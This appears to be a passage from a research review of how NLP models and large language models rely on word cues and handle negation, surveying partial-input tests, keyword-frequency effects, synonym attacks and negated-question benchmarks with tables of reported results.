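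Niven and Kao then built a test in which cues in the warrants could not help. They added a copy of each item with the claim negated, which made the other warrant correct, so each warrant was correct once and wrong once. For example, if the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. BERT's best score on this test was 53 percent, and its median was 50.5 percent.

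A model that chooses the same warrant whatever the claim gets exactly one of the two versions right, so it scores 50 percent. BERT's result shows that its choices hardly depended on the claim in any useful way. Word cues could explain this, but the model could also have chosen the warrant that is more plausible in itself. For example, other search engines don't redirect to Google, so a model that relied on this fact would get the original item right and its negated copy wrong. Niven and Kao's conclusion that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension" is fair as a description of this test, but their result doesn't show how much of the 77 percent came from "not" and how much from other words or general knowledge.

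The test figures in the table show that "not" can't have contributed much to BERT's score. The warrant with "not" was right in only 52 percent of the test items where the cue applied, so following it was hardly better than guessing. A model that always followed "not" when it could, and got every other item right, would score 0.77 × 0.52 + 0.23, or 63 percent. BERT scored 14 points higher than that in its best run and 8 points higher with the warrants alone, so it must often have chosen the warrant without "not". Niven and Kao found other cues, including "is", "do", "are" and "will not". They also report that BERT relied less on "not" than simpler models did in the items that were easy for it, and they suggest that it had learned when to ignore the word.

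How to interpret the 53 percent depends on the training data. Niven and Kao write that they trained BERT on the original arguments, without negated claims, but the caption of their results table mentions adversarial training data. If the text is right, little in BERT's training would have taught it that negating a claim changes the answer. They add that training on negated claims raised the score above chance, which they attribute to new cues formed by combinations of words in the claim and warrant.

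Schuster and colleagues balanced FEVER in a similar way. For each pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair that stated the opposite fact, then combined each claim with both pieces of evidence. As a result, every phrase in a claim, including "did not", occurs equally often under "supports" and "refutes". BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2 percent on ordinary pairs with these two labels to 58.3 percent on the new ones. A model that read only the claims would get 50 percent on the new pairs. This is stronger evidence that models trained on full inputs rely on cues, because BERT was given the evidence and still often got the answer wrong. Accuracy may also have fallen because many of the new sentences, such as one about an American Tim Roth, contradict what BERT learned in pre-training.

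### Testing without the premise

Aspillaga and colleagues seemed to find the opposite for NLI. They trained models on full MultiNLI pairs, then tested them without the premises. RoBERTa, XLNet and BERT scored 35.2, 35.4 and 35.5 percent, about the same as always choosing the most common label (35.4 percent). The Nie–Bansal system, an older network, scored 45.2 percent. Aspillaga and colleagues concluded that the three Transformers had learned to relate the two sentences, and that only the older models used cues in the hypotheses.

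This test measures something different from the similar one that Gururangan and colleagues ran. Their classifier was trained on hypotheses alone, so it learned whatever cues they contained, and its score measures those cues in the data. The Transformers were trained with a premise in every example, so a missing premise was a new kind of input for them. They might have responded by giving almost the same label every time, which would explain why all three scored so close to 35.4 percent. Such a model could still rely on "nobody" or "never" whenever a premise is present. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) object in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that when part of the input is missing, a tester can't tell whether the model needs that part or is merely reacting to an unfamiliar input.

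The test that *SEA-NLI* (2026) uses to rule out simple cues in its data may be too weak to detect them. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 scored between 21 and 29 on F1 when they saw only the hypotheses, and *SEA-NLI* concludes that its data is free of such cues because these scores are below the chance level of 33.3 percent. But if the models had not been trained on the hypotheses, they had no opportunity to learn the dataset's particular cues. The comparison with chance is also doubtful, because if the F1 is an average over three equally common labels, a model that always gives the same label scores only about 17.

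Elazar and colleagues proposed replacing the premise instead of removing it. They paired each hypothesis with a premise from another, randomly chosen example, which nearly always makes "neutral" the right label. They checked 50 such MultiNLI pairs by hand and found no exceptions. Then they took the cases in which a model had originally answered "entailment" or "contradiction" and counted how often it kept that answer with the new premise. Fine-tuned models did so in 18 to 53 percent of cases, including 36 percent for the large version of BERT and 30 percent for the large version of RoBERTa. Since the new premise had nothing to do with the hypothesis, these answers must have come largely from the hypothesis. This result contradicts the conclusion that Aspillaga and colleagues drew from removing the premises.

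The result depends on the dataset. On RTE, where hypotheses alone reveal much less about the label, the same kinds of models kept at most 3 percent of their answers. In reading comprehension, models also changed nearly all their answers when the passage changed, even though the questions contained strong cues. So a model trained on a dataset with many cues does not necessarily depend on them.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, found that RoBERTa can often choose the right label even when the cues favor another. They chose SNLI pairs that a simpler model had got right, usually because the hypothesis alone indicated the label, and rewrote the premise so that another label became correct. In one pair, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise set in a green field. When they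 changed the setting to the Sahara, the premise entailed the hypothesis. On the 300 rewritten pairs, RoBERTa averaged 73 percent accuracy, compared with 91 percent on ordinary SNLI pairs, and a bag-of-words model scored 16 percent. RoBERTa was right on 90 percent of the pairs changed from contradiction to entailment, but on only 42 percent of those changed from neutral to entailment.

These findings are compatible. A rewritten premise gives clear evidence for a new label, while a random premise gives no information about the hypothesis. RoBERTa may use the premise in both cases but rely on the hypothesis when the premise doesn't help. The two studies also used different datasets, because Elazar and colleagues excluded SNLI after finding that a random premise made "neutral" the correct label in only 70 percent of the pairs they checked.

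Models can rely on the hypothesis even without fine-tuning. When Elazar and colleagues gave GPT-3 MultiNLI pairs with instructions but no worked examples, it kept 7 percent of its answers after the premise changed. It kept 34 percent with one worked example per label in the prompt and 38 percent with three, although its accuracy on ordinary pairs improved. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 may have memorized MultiNLI during pre-training. Memorization alone wouldn't explain why the model kept far fewer answers without examples, so the examples probably made it rely less on the premise. Flan-T5-XL, a smaller model trained on a large collection of tasks, kept only about 1 percent of its answers with or without examples.

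## What happens when keyword frequencies change

"Nobody" is a cue for contradiction only because it occurs mostly in contradictions, so its value as a cue depends on a frequency. But "keyword frequency" can mean three different quantities, and a change in one may leave the others as they were. Take the word "dull" in the film review "The plot is dull":

- Count in the input is how many times the word occurs in the text that the model classifies. Writing "The plot is dull, dull" raises it from one to two.
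- Class frequency is how often the word occurs in training examples of one label compared with the others. Adding many positive reviews with the phrase "never dull" to the training data would make "dull" a weaker sign of a negative review.
- Corpus frequency is how common the word is in general text. A tester can't change that for "dull", but can replace it with a rarer word, as in "The plot is soporific".

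Changing a class frequency requires changing the training data and retraining the model, as Du and colleagues did when they added a rare quotation mark to entailed pairs. Most studies do something easier and replace words in the input with others that have a different class frequency or corpus frequency. Such a replacement usually changes the meaning as well, because few words are exact synonyms.

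### Repeating words

Moradi and Samwald repeated a random word in each test item, as in "What is another name name for vitamin B1?" BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.2 to 87.6 percent, and its F1 for finding names in news stories fell from 92.6 to 83.1. It lost only 1.1 points on sorting questions by type and 2.0 on answer selection. The study's 20 human judges found that 94 percent of items with repeated words, typos or changed verb forms were understandable and had kept their meaning.

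A model that only counted words should cope well too. Suppose a sentiment model gives each word w a score s(w), which is positive if the word suggests a good review and negative if it suggests a bad one. The model multiplies each score by the word's count in the input, c(w), and adds up the results:

- S = sum of c(w) × s(w) over all the words in the review.

The model answers "positive" if S, the sum of the word scores, is above zero. Repeating a word adds its score again. If the review has L words and the tester picks one at random, the average change is S / L, which has the same sign as S, so repetition reinforces the model's original answer on average. The answer changes only if S was close to zero and the repeated word's score has the opposite sign, and some of those changes will correct a wrong answer. A loss of 4.6 points is hard to explain this way, but not impossible, because film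 reviews are short and one word can matter a lot.

The larger loss on names is less informative because some of it may come from the scoring. When the repeated word is part of a name, as in "Bill Bill Clinton", it is unclear whether the correct name has two words or three.

The tautology test gives stronger evidence against the idea that the models count words. Adding one copy of "and true is true" to the end of each MultiNLI hypothesis lowered XLNet's accuracy by 18 points, or 20 percent of its original value. When Aspillaga and colleagues appended two, three, four and five copies, accuracy rose with each extra copy until it was almost back to its original level. BERT and RoBERTa behaved similarly.

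One copy adds the word "true" to the hypothesis twice, and five copies add it ten times. Keyword frequency can't explain the recovery, because if each "true" pushed the model towards the wrong label, five copies would do the most damage. Word overlap can't explain it either, because each extra copy lowers the overlap. One possible explanation is that five identical clauses are easy to recognise as filler, while a single clause looks like a claim that the premise has to support.

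This recovery may not extend to other models. GPT-4 lost 18 points in Yuan and colleagues' test, which used five copies of clauses such as "and red is red". The repeated clauses in both studies contain no negation. Repeating "not" would be a poor test of word counting, because a second "not" can cancel the first.

### Replacing words with ones from another class

Synonym attacks replace words until the classifier changes its answer. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran four such attacks on BERT and counted how often each original word and its replacement occurred in its training data. They also checked whether the word was relatively most frequent in the correct class, dividing its occurrences in each class by the total number of words in that class.

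| Dataset | Attack | Median occurrences: original, replacement | Most frequent in the correct class: original, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | TextFooler | 736, 18 | 67%, 25% |
| News topics | PWWS | 889, 24 | 60%, 16% |
| News topics | BERT-Attack | 585, 344 | 66%, 23% |
| News topics | BAE | 617, 4 | 53%, 9% |
| Yelp reviews | TextFooler | 4,240, 19 | 73%, 45% |
| Yelp reviews | PWWS | 5,715, 13 | 75%, 34% |
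| Yelp reviews | BERT-Attack | 4,521, 3,398 | 75%, 36% |
| Yelp reviews | BAE | 4,601, 44 | 76%, 42% |

The news dataset has four topics and the Yelp dataset has two labels, so a word unrelated to class would be most frequent in the correct class about 25 percent of the time for news and 50 percent for Yelp. TextFooler's replacements come close to these figures, so this attack seems to work mainly by removing words associated with the correct class, and less by adding words associated with another. The other three attacks more often added words associated with another class, at least on the Yelp reviews.

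Most of the replacements were also rare, which could disrupt BERT whatever class they were most frequent in. Only BERT-Attack used replacements that were nearly as common in training as the original words, so rarity can't explain much of its success. On Yelp, just 36 percent of its replacements were most frequent in the correct class.

These figures don't prove that BERT was counting class frequencies. A word can be common in negative reviews because it means something negative, and BERT may then be right to change its answer. Hauser and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, whether a replacement had kept the meaning of the surrounding text. Only 24 percent of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5, and the other attacks did worse. Most attacks replace several words. If each replacement has a 24 percent chance of keeping the meaning, an attack with two replacements has a chance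 of about 6 percent, and one with three about 1 percent. On this basis, the researchers estimated that between 96 and 99 percent of successful attacks change the meaning.

Comparing the replacements that fooled BERT with those the attacks tried and rejected would also help. The original words were common and strongly tied to the correct class, so almost any substitute would be rarer and less strongly tied to that class, whether or not the substitute fooled BERT.

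### How common negation is in the training data

Inserting a negation into every item of a test set also makes its word frequencies differ from those of the training data. The size of the difference depends on how common negation was in training. Most papers use figures from Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), who ran a negation detector on millions of English sentences for *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*. In 2022, Hossain and colleagues added eight datasets for other tasks. The table gives the percentage of sentences with at least one negation.

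| General English | % | NLI datasets | % | Other datasets | % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written conversations | 29.9 | MultiNLI | 22.6 | WSC (pronouns) | 26.2 |
| Film reviews | 29.0 | RTE | 7.2 | SST-2 (film reviews) | 16.0 |
| Books | 28.5 | SNLI | 1.2 | CommonsenseQA | 14.5 |
| Spoken conversations | 27.4 | | | QNLI (answers to questions) | 8.7 |
| Book reviews | 22.6 | | | WiC (word senses) | 8.2 |
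| OntoNotes (mixed texts) | 17.1 | | | QQP (duplicate questions) | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia | 8.7 | | | STS-B (similarity) | 7.1 |
| | | | | COPA (causes and effects) | 0.8 |

SNLI has few negations because its premises are photo captions, which usually describe what a picture shows rather than what is missing from it.

The figure of about 9 percent that also circulates for NLI datasets is misleading. In *Generating Diverse Negations from Affirmative Sentences*, Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki (2024) write that "some natural language inference benchmarks have around 8.7%", but in the 2022 study that figure is for QNLI alone, a question-answering dataset recast as an inference task. The rate is more than twice as high in MultiNLI and about a seventh as high in SNLI. QNLI's passages come from Wikipedia, where 8.7 percent of sentences also contain a negation, so QNLI's rate is probably normal for its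 source. Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki also include Wikipedia among the kinds of text in which 22.6 to 29.9 percent of sentences contain a negation, although its rate is far lower.

These are percentages of sentences, and an NLI item usually has two. The share of items containing a negation is therefore one to two times as high, or roughly 23 to 45 percent for MultiNLI and 1.2 to 2.4 percent for SNLI. Appending "and false is not true" raises the share to 100 percent, which is two to four times the share in MultiNLI. A model trained on MultiNLI has already seen many thousands of negations, so their rarity is unlikely to explain the large losses on that test.

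For a model trained on SNLI, the increase is at least fortyfold. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Wallace and colleagues in which adding negation words to SNLI hypotheses reduced accuracy almost to zero when the correct label was "entailment" or "neutral". The added words caused a much stronger over-reaction than the appended clause did on MultiNLI. This fits the class frequencies, since over 90 percent of SNLI's uses of "Nobody" are in contradictions. Some of the answers marked wrong may be right, though, because adding "nobody" to the start of a hypothesis can change its meaning.

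The role of negations in the training data also matters. In 2020, Hossain and colleagues took 100 pairs with a negation from each of the three NLI datasets and checked whether removing it would change the correct label. In MultiNLI, it would for 76 percent of the contradictions, 22 percent of the entailed pairs and 17 percent of the neutral ones. For SNLI, the figures were 76, 62 and 7 percent. A model trained on MultiNLI could therefore do well by treating a negation as a sign of contradiction, which would lead it to over-react, or by ignoring it, which would lead it to under-react.

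If practice with relevant negations helps, models should do worst on datasets that contain few of them. The 2022 figures allow a rough check. The estimated number of relevant negations in a dataset is its number of sentences multiplied by the share that contain a negation and by the share of those negations that affect the correct answer. The last column shows how much lower RoBERTa scored when the negation affected the answer than when it didn't, as a percentage of the higher score.

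| Dataset | Sentences | Negations that affect the answer | Estimated number of them | RoBERTa's relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 70,042 | 37.0% | 4,100 | 9% |
| QQP | 1,590,482 | 2.6% | 3,300 | 21% |
| CommonsenseQA | 12,102 | 54.9% | 960 | 24% |
| QNLI | 231,338 | 2.3% | 460 | 27% |
| STS-B | 17,256 | 4.4% | 50 | 33% |

The fewer relevant negations a dataset contains, the larger the loss. This pattern could be a coincidence, because there are only five datasets, their tasks differ in difficulty, and the losses on QQP, QNLI and STS-B each rest on fewer than 30 examples. The estimated numbers of negations also include test items, which a model doesn't train on. Hossain and colleagues looked at the share of relevant negations instead of their number and found it only weakly related to the loss. For example, CommonsenseQA and QQP have similar losses, although the share is 20 times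 as large in CommonsenseQA.

Fine-tuning on negated examples may not be enough for harder data. In 2020, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned models on some of their new negated pairs, but the models still performed poorly on the pairs from MultiNLI, which has the longest texts and the most negations of the three NLI datasets.

### Common and rare verbs

Corpus frequency can be a cue too. If Ann whispers to Bob, she talks to him, but if she talks to him, she may not be whispering. Valid inferences often go from a specific verb to a more general one, and general verbs tend to be more common. A model could therefore often get the right answer by checking whether the verb in the hypothesis is more common than the verb in the premise.

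In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) investigated whether models do this. They took word frequencies from WordFreq, a collection of counts from many kinds of text, and averaged them over the verbs in each sentence. For a hypothesis h and a premise p, they define

- Bias(h, p) = Freq(h) − Freq(p).

The bias is positive when the hypothesis has more common verbs than the premise. In all four datasets the researchers examined, the average bias was positive for entailed pairs and negative for the others. The bias was very large in a dataset built from entailment graphs, which are networks that record which verbs imply others. Among the entailed pairs in that dataset, the average verb frequency was 36 for premises and 209 for hypotheses (in the researchers' units). In MultiNLI, the averages were 69.3 and 72.7, so the cue is much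 weaker.

They tested models on Levy/Holt, a dataset of short sentence pairs with one verb and the same two names in each sentence. They used the pairs in which the inference works in only one direction, as it does from "Google bought YouTube" to "Google owns YouTube". They split these pairs into two groups:

- consistent items, which are entailed pairs with the more common verb in the hypothesis and non-entailed pairs with the more common verb in the premise;
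- adversarial items, in which the frequencies are the other way round.

A model that answered "entailed" whenever the bias was positive would get every consistent item right and every adversarial item wrong. The table shows AUC (area under the curve), which summarizes how well a model's confidence separates entailed pairs from the others across all cut-offs; higher is better.

| Model | Consistent | Adversarial | Gap |
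|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 12.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, tuned on entailment graphs | 85.2 | 62.5 | 22.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, tuned on RTE | 74.0 | 57.5 | 16.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, tuned on MultiNLI | 72.3 | 58.9 | 13.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 8.1 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned on entailment graphs | 83.6 | 58.8 | 24.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 13.7 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, tuned on entailment graphs | 85.3 | 69.7 | 15.6 |

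Every model did better on the consistent items than on the adversarial ones. Tuning LLaMA-3-8B on entailment graphs raised its score on the consistent items by 11 points but hardly changed its score on the adversarial items. The model had learned something that helped only when the frequency cue gave the right answer. Tuning on MultiNLI, where the cue is weak, widened the gap by only about 1 point. This difference would be expected if the models learn the cue from the tuning data, although the entailment-graph data also resembles Levy/Holt in other ways.

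Cheng and colleagues suggest that frequency works as a stand-in for generality. In pairs of specific and general verbs from WordNet, a dictionary database, they found that the general verbs had an average frequency of 12.18 and the specific ones 4.13. This link makes frequency a useful cue, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. A model that made no use of frequency, but had learned that "whisper" implies "talk", would also do better on the consistent items.

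Splitting existing items into two groups gives weaker evidence than an intervention, in which a researcher changes only the frequency and sees whether the answer changes. The two groups contain different verbs, and the adversarial items may involve less familiar inferences or more doubtful labels. An intervention could keep the premise "Ann whispered to Bob" and compare the hypotheses "Ann talked to Bob" and "Ann conversed with Bob". Both follow from the premise, so if a model accepted the first more often, that would be much better evidence that frequency affects its answers. *Adam's Law* (2026) uses this kind of design, comparing models' performance on paraphrases that differ in frequency.

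The effect of tuning is better evidence than the original gap, because the same items were tested before and after. However, the consistent items may have been easier to improve on. The relation between bias and correct answers also differs between the two models. Among the entailed pairs, the average bias was 48.6 for those that LLaMA-3-8B got right and 7.4 for those it got wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, the averages were nearly the same, at 45.6 and 44.3.

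### Rare words and rare combinations

Classifiers may also have trouble with rare words simply because they had little practice with them. In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured this for sequences of words as well as single words. An n-gram is a sequence of n neighbouring words, so "very small" is a 2-gram. If φ(g) is the number of times the n-gram g occurs in the classifier's training data, then the n-gram frequency of a text x with L words is the average over all its n-grams:

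- Φₙ(x) = [φ(g₁) + φ(g₂) + … + φ(g_{L−n+1})] / (L − n + 1).

The researchers call a drop in this average "n-gram frequency descend". The counts behind Φ₁ ignore the labels and come from the task's training data rather than a general English corpus, though words that are rare in English will usually be rare in the training data too.

In one study, researchers ran six word-replacement attacks on three types of classifier, using film reviews and news stories. Single-word frequency fell in 91.3 percent of the successful attacks, and 2-gram frequency fell in 93.5 percent. The 2-gram measure picks up some odd wording that the single-word measure misses. For example, one attack changed "impressed by this tired retread" to "stunning by this tired retread". "Stunning" occurred 22 times in the training data and "impressed" 6 times, but neither of the 2-grams that "stunning" formed with its neighbours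 occurred there.

Most words in any vocabulary are rare, so most replacements for a common word would be rarer than the original. Such high percentages therefore don't by themselves show that rarity fools classifiers. To test this, Lu and colleagues also replaced words in film reviews at random, sometimes with rarer words and sometimes with more common ones. A classifier was about as confident in the correct label after the more common replacements as it was on the original reviews, but less confident after the rarer ones. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of frequency, because both sets of reviews contain replaced words, though rare synonyms may still fit their context worse than common ones. The researchers then used frequency to generate training examples as a defence against attacks.

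*FreqBLiMP* (2026) controls the context more tightly. It tests models on pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, in versions with common, rare and very rare words. In one set of passive sentences, seven models gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability in an average of 80.4 percent of pairs with common words and 65.8 percent of pairs with very rare ones. In a set about causative verbs, the averages were nearly the same, at 73.8 and 74.1 percent. But when six models answered yes-or-no questions about that set, their accuracy fell from 93.1 percent with common words to 83.9 percent with very rare words. *FreqBLiMP* attributes such results to a combination of rarity, the grammar of individual words and the familiarity of the construction, not to a general loss of grammatical knowledge.

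Attempts to find words that make a prompt robust have been less successful. For *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) altered the instructions given to language models and called a prompt "vulnerable" if performance fell by more than 10 percent and "robust" otherwise. For each word, they calculated

- robust share = occurrences in robust prompts / occurrences in all prompts.

This resembles a class frequency, with "robust" and "vulnerable" as the classes, and is unrelated to how common the word is in English. The analysis covered prompts for the T5-large model on two tasks, judging grammar and recognising paraphrases. On the grammar task, "answering" occurred mostly in robust prompts and "answer" in vulnerable ones. On the paraphrase task, the same words tended to occur in both kinds of prompt. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the context of a word matters more than its presence.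 The data could not have supported a stronger conclusion about single words, because all the altered prompts for each task came from only 12 originals. A word that occurred in just one original would look robust or vulnerable depending on the rest of that prompt.

### Do these effects share a cause with failures on negation?

Negation is common, so models' difficulty with rare words can't explain why they fail on sentences like "I didn't love the food". *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) points out that models still don't learn to handle negation well in pre-training. Adding "not" to a review would usually raise its average word frequency as measured in *Less is More*, and random replacements that raised this average did little harm.

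Rarity could explain part of the damage from an appended clause, because hypotheses in the training data hardly ever end with "and false is not true" or "and true is true". This would fit the training-data gap Liu and colleagues identified. The damage depends on where the clause goes, though. Zhu and colleagues added tautologies, with and without "not", to the instructions in a prompt instead of to the text under test. Performance fell by 11 percent on average, the smallest loss from any of their seven kinds of edit, while the most harmful kind of word replacement caused a 33 percent loss.

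Over-reaction is more closely connected to frequency, through how often each negation word appears under each label. A model trained on SNLI can learn to associate "nobody" with contradiction, much as a model trained on entailment graphs can learn to associate common verbs with entailment. Both rules usually hold in the training data but fail on items that reverse the pattern. The connection is well supported for words that occur mostly under one label, but weaker for "not", which is spread more evenly across the labels.

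Under-reaction is harder to attribute to the frequency of negation words, since a model that ignores "not" isn't using it as a cue. Zhou and colleagues found that models do detect the negation, but that a shortcut favouring the un-negated answer outweighs it, and they traced this shortcut to pre-training. Yoon and colleagues also found that a bias towards particular answers is one reason models repeat the original answer. If frequency plays a part here, it is probably the frequency of "Madrid" near "the capital of Spain" rather than the frequency of "not". Changing only the number of negation words also seems to be a limited remedy. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, further pre-training on sentences with reversed polarity consistently helped more than training that only added or removed negation words.

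## How large language models answer negated questions

A generative language model writes its own answer instead of choosing a label, so a tester can ask it a negated question and check whether it gives the answer that the negation rules out. Giving that answer is the clearest kind of under-reaction. A model can also apply the "not" to the wrong part of the sentence, or treat a negated question as a prompt to agree.

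### Model size and instruction tuning

In 2023, *Language models are not naysayers* had models complete sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of". Each sentence came with a list of wrong completions, in this case "NSAID", "painkiller", "drug" and "medicine". The score is an error rate, so lower is better:

- weighted hit rate = probability of the listed wrong words among the model's top k completions / total probability of those k completions.

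The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, had the lowest error rate. GPT-J, a related model with 6 billion parameters, scored 0.083, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 0.172. The study concluded that larger models are less sensitive to negation.

Larger models' greater knowledge could explain much of this trend. A small model that never learned that ibuprofen is a painkiller will seldom write "painkiller", with or without "isn't". The study links the trend to larger models memorizing more of their training data. It is harder to explain this way why error rates rose sharply when the prompt first stated the fact, as in "An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of". The models were repeating a word they had just read, even though the negation ruled it out.

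The study also used several NLI tests, including the 4,500 pairs to which Hossain and colleagues had added "not" in 2020. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 with extra training in following instructions, called instruction tuning. For the last column, the prompt also included a note that the question required reasoning about negation.

| Test | Chance | GPT-J | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT with hint |
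|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated SNLI pairs | 33 | 31.6 | 26.7 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
| Negated MultiNLI pairs | 33 | 27.5 | 35.9 | 54.8 | 62.5 |
| Negated RTE pairs | 50 | 21.1 | 52.5 | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| Pairs with "not" on part of a sentence | 33 | 29.8 | 46.9 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| MoNLI | 50 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 |

Instruction tuning raised GPT-3's scores on the first four tests by 18 to 37 points. The gain was much greater than the difference between GPT-J and the far larger GPT-3 on the negated SNLI and MultiNLI pairs, smaller on the RTE pairs, and about the same on the fourth test. Instruction tuning did not help with sentence completion, where InstructGPT's error rate of 0.195 was slightly worse than GPT-3's. The gains may also come partly from similar exercises in InstructGPT's training data, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The low scores of GPT-J and GPT-3 are weak evidence about negation,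 because models of that generation did little better than guess on ordinary NLI pairs.

MoNLI is the exception because negation reverses the direction of an inference. Anyone who owns a dog owns a mammal, but someone who does not own a dog may still own another mammal. The study suggests that InstructGPT also applied the first rule to negated sentences, and an explanation that ChatGPT wrote for one such pair contained this mistake. ChatGPT did well on other difficult examples in a small trial, so the study says its main findings may not hold for newer models.

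*This is not a Dataset* (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a much larger set of true and false sentences. Models judged the affirmative sentences well but relied on superficial cues for the negated ones, and the cues they learned in fine-tuning did not work on other kinds of negated sentence. The paper suggests that models get little practice with negation in pre-training, because "not" seldom helps them predict the other words in a text.

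### Repeating the original answer

The test that Yoon and colleagues published in October 2026 avoids the problem of missing knowledge by scoring a negated question only if the model answered the plain version correctly. They took their questions from six existing datasets:

| Source | Subject | Example with "not" | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Facts | "What is not the capital of India?" | 37,426 |
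| RippleEdits | Facts, as unfinished statements | "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not" | 14,150 |
| PhantomWiki | Relations in invented worlds | "Who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" | 5,668 |
| SynthWorlds | Reasoning about an invented world | "Who did not influence the field of work of Vail Thorne?" | 840 |
| GQA | Photographs | "What is not the color of the clean shirt?" | 15,912 |
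| PTR | Images of objects and their parts | "What is not the color of the sleep area of the bed?" | 31,052 |

Each example pairs a plain question with a version negated by "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". There are 105,048 examples, half of which form the test set. The next table shows how often each model changes its answer when the question is negated, so a higher figure means fewer repeated answers. Llama and OLMo can't process images.

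| Model | PopQA | RippleEdits | PhantomWiki | SynthWorlds | GQA | PTR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.3 | 13.5 | 26.8 | 32.2 | – | – | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 40.8 | 14.1 | 66.4 | 35.0 | 46.3 | 31.8 | 39.1 |
| OLMo 3-7B | 56.2 | 32.0 | 65.3 | 30.5 | – | – | 46.0 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 58.1 | 31.1 | 50.4 | 42.3 | 58.3 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.3 | 43.6 | 39.1 | 31.6 | 61.4 | 57.1 | 48.0 |
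| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.4 | 52.5 | 63.3 | 24.5 | 55.2 | 66.2 | 52.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.3 | 51.0 | 67.0 | 34.9 | 73.7 | 68.6 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 68.2 | 44.8 | 70.1 | 42.9 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 62.6 |

Even the best model repeated its answer more than a third of the time when the question was negated. When models did change their answer, the new one was of the right type in 87 to 98 percent of cases. The main failure here is therefore that models often kept their answer when they should have changed it. There is little sign that they misunderstood what type of answer the question called for.

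Larger models did better within the Gemma 3 family, with the average rising from 39.1 percent for the smallest to 62.6 percent for the largest. This reverses the 2023 trend, although the improvement with size doesn't hold on PhantomWiki. Across families, size and general ability are poor predictors of how well a model handles negated questions. GPT-5.6 Luna answered more of the plain questions correctly than any of the open models, yet on every source it repeated its answers more often than Gemma 3-27B did. On the four text sources alone, Luna averaged 42.4 percent, below OLMo's 46.0 percent.

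The averages count each source equally, so SynthWorlds, with about 420 test examples, has the same weight as PopQA, with more than 18,000. A model that got half of the SynthWorlds questions right would be scored on roughly 200 examples, many of them versions of the same question. All eight models scored under 43 percent on SynthWorlds, and leaving it out would raise every average except Llama's, which would fall slightly.

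After a question was negated, the six open models tended to repeat their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, though the strength of this link varied by model. Yoon and colleagues measured confidence by the probability a model assigned to the words of its original answer. The result is surprising, because a person who is certain that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easier to avoid answering "Madrid" when asked which city is not the capital.

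Models often gave the same favourite answer to many negated questions of one kind. They were also less likely to change their original answer if it was this favourite, in 42 of 44 combinations of model and source. Gemma 3-12B changed its answer in 34.2 percent of such cases and 53.2 percent of the others. Some of this gap may result from defining the favourite as the most frequent answer to the negated questions in the same test. If a model often repeats "blue" for some unrelated reason, "blue" is more likely to count as the favourite.

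The "not" can affect a model even when the model repeats its original answer, as Zhou and colleagues' sensitivity scores showed. Yoon and colleagues, who also examined the models' internals, concluded that the effect against the original answer is often too weak to change it.

### Is "What is not the capital of Spain?" a fair question?

People seldom ask for something that is not the capital of Spain. Someone who was sent this question might well assume that "not" was a typo for "now" and reply "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues did not screen out questions that sound unnatural, because they told GPT-5.6 Luna to judge whether each question was grammatical and clear, not whether it sounded natural. They also report no results from people answering the same questions, so nobody knows how often a person would give the answer to the original question.

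The link between confidence and repeated answers doesn't show whether a model ignores "not" or treats it as a mistake in the question. A model that ignores "not" would repeat its most confident answers, but so would one that treats the word as a mistake, because a mistake is more plausible when the question without "not" has an obvious answer.

RippleEdits offers some evidence against the slip explanation. "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not" is an odd statement to complete, but completing it with his real occupation makes it false. Claude Sonnet 5 still made this kind of error in 49 percent of cases, and Llama 3.1-8B in 86.5 percent. Separate results for "by no means" would be more informative, because nobody types that by accident, but the published averages combine the four forms of negation. The form does matter, since Gemma 3-12B repeated its answer for some versions and changed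 it for others on 150 of the 400 factual questions in one analysis.

The scoring is more reliable than the questions. Three of the researchers checked Luna's judgements on a sample of Gemma 3-12B's answers, and their majority verdict on repetition matched Luna's in 98 percent of cases.

Stronger models than GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 were available by the end of 2026, and the results for these eight models can't be used to predict how others would perform. The study also doesn't report whether the two closed models reasoned before answering. A model that first restates the question might take the "not" into account, so the rates for Luna and Sonnet apply only to the settings used in the study.

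### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

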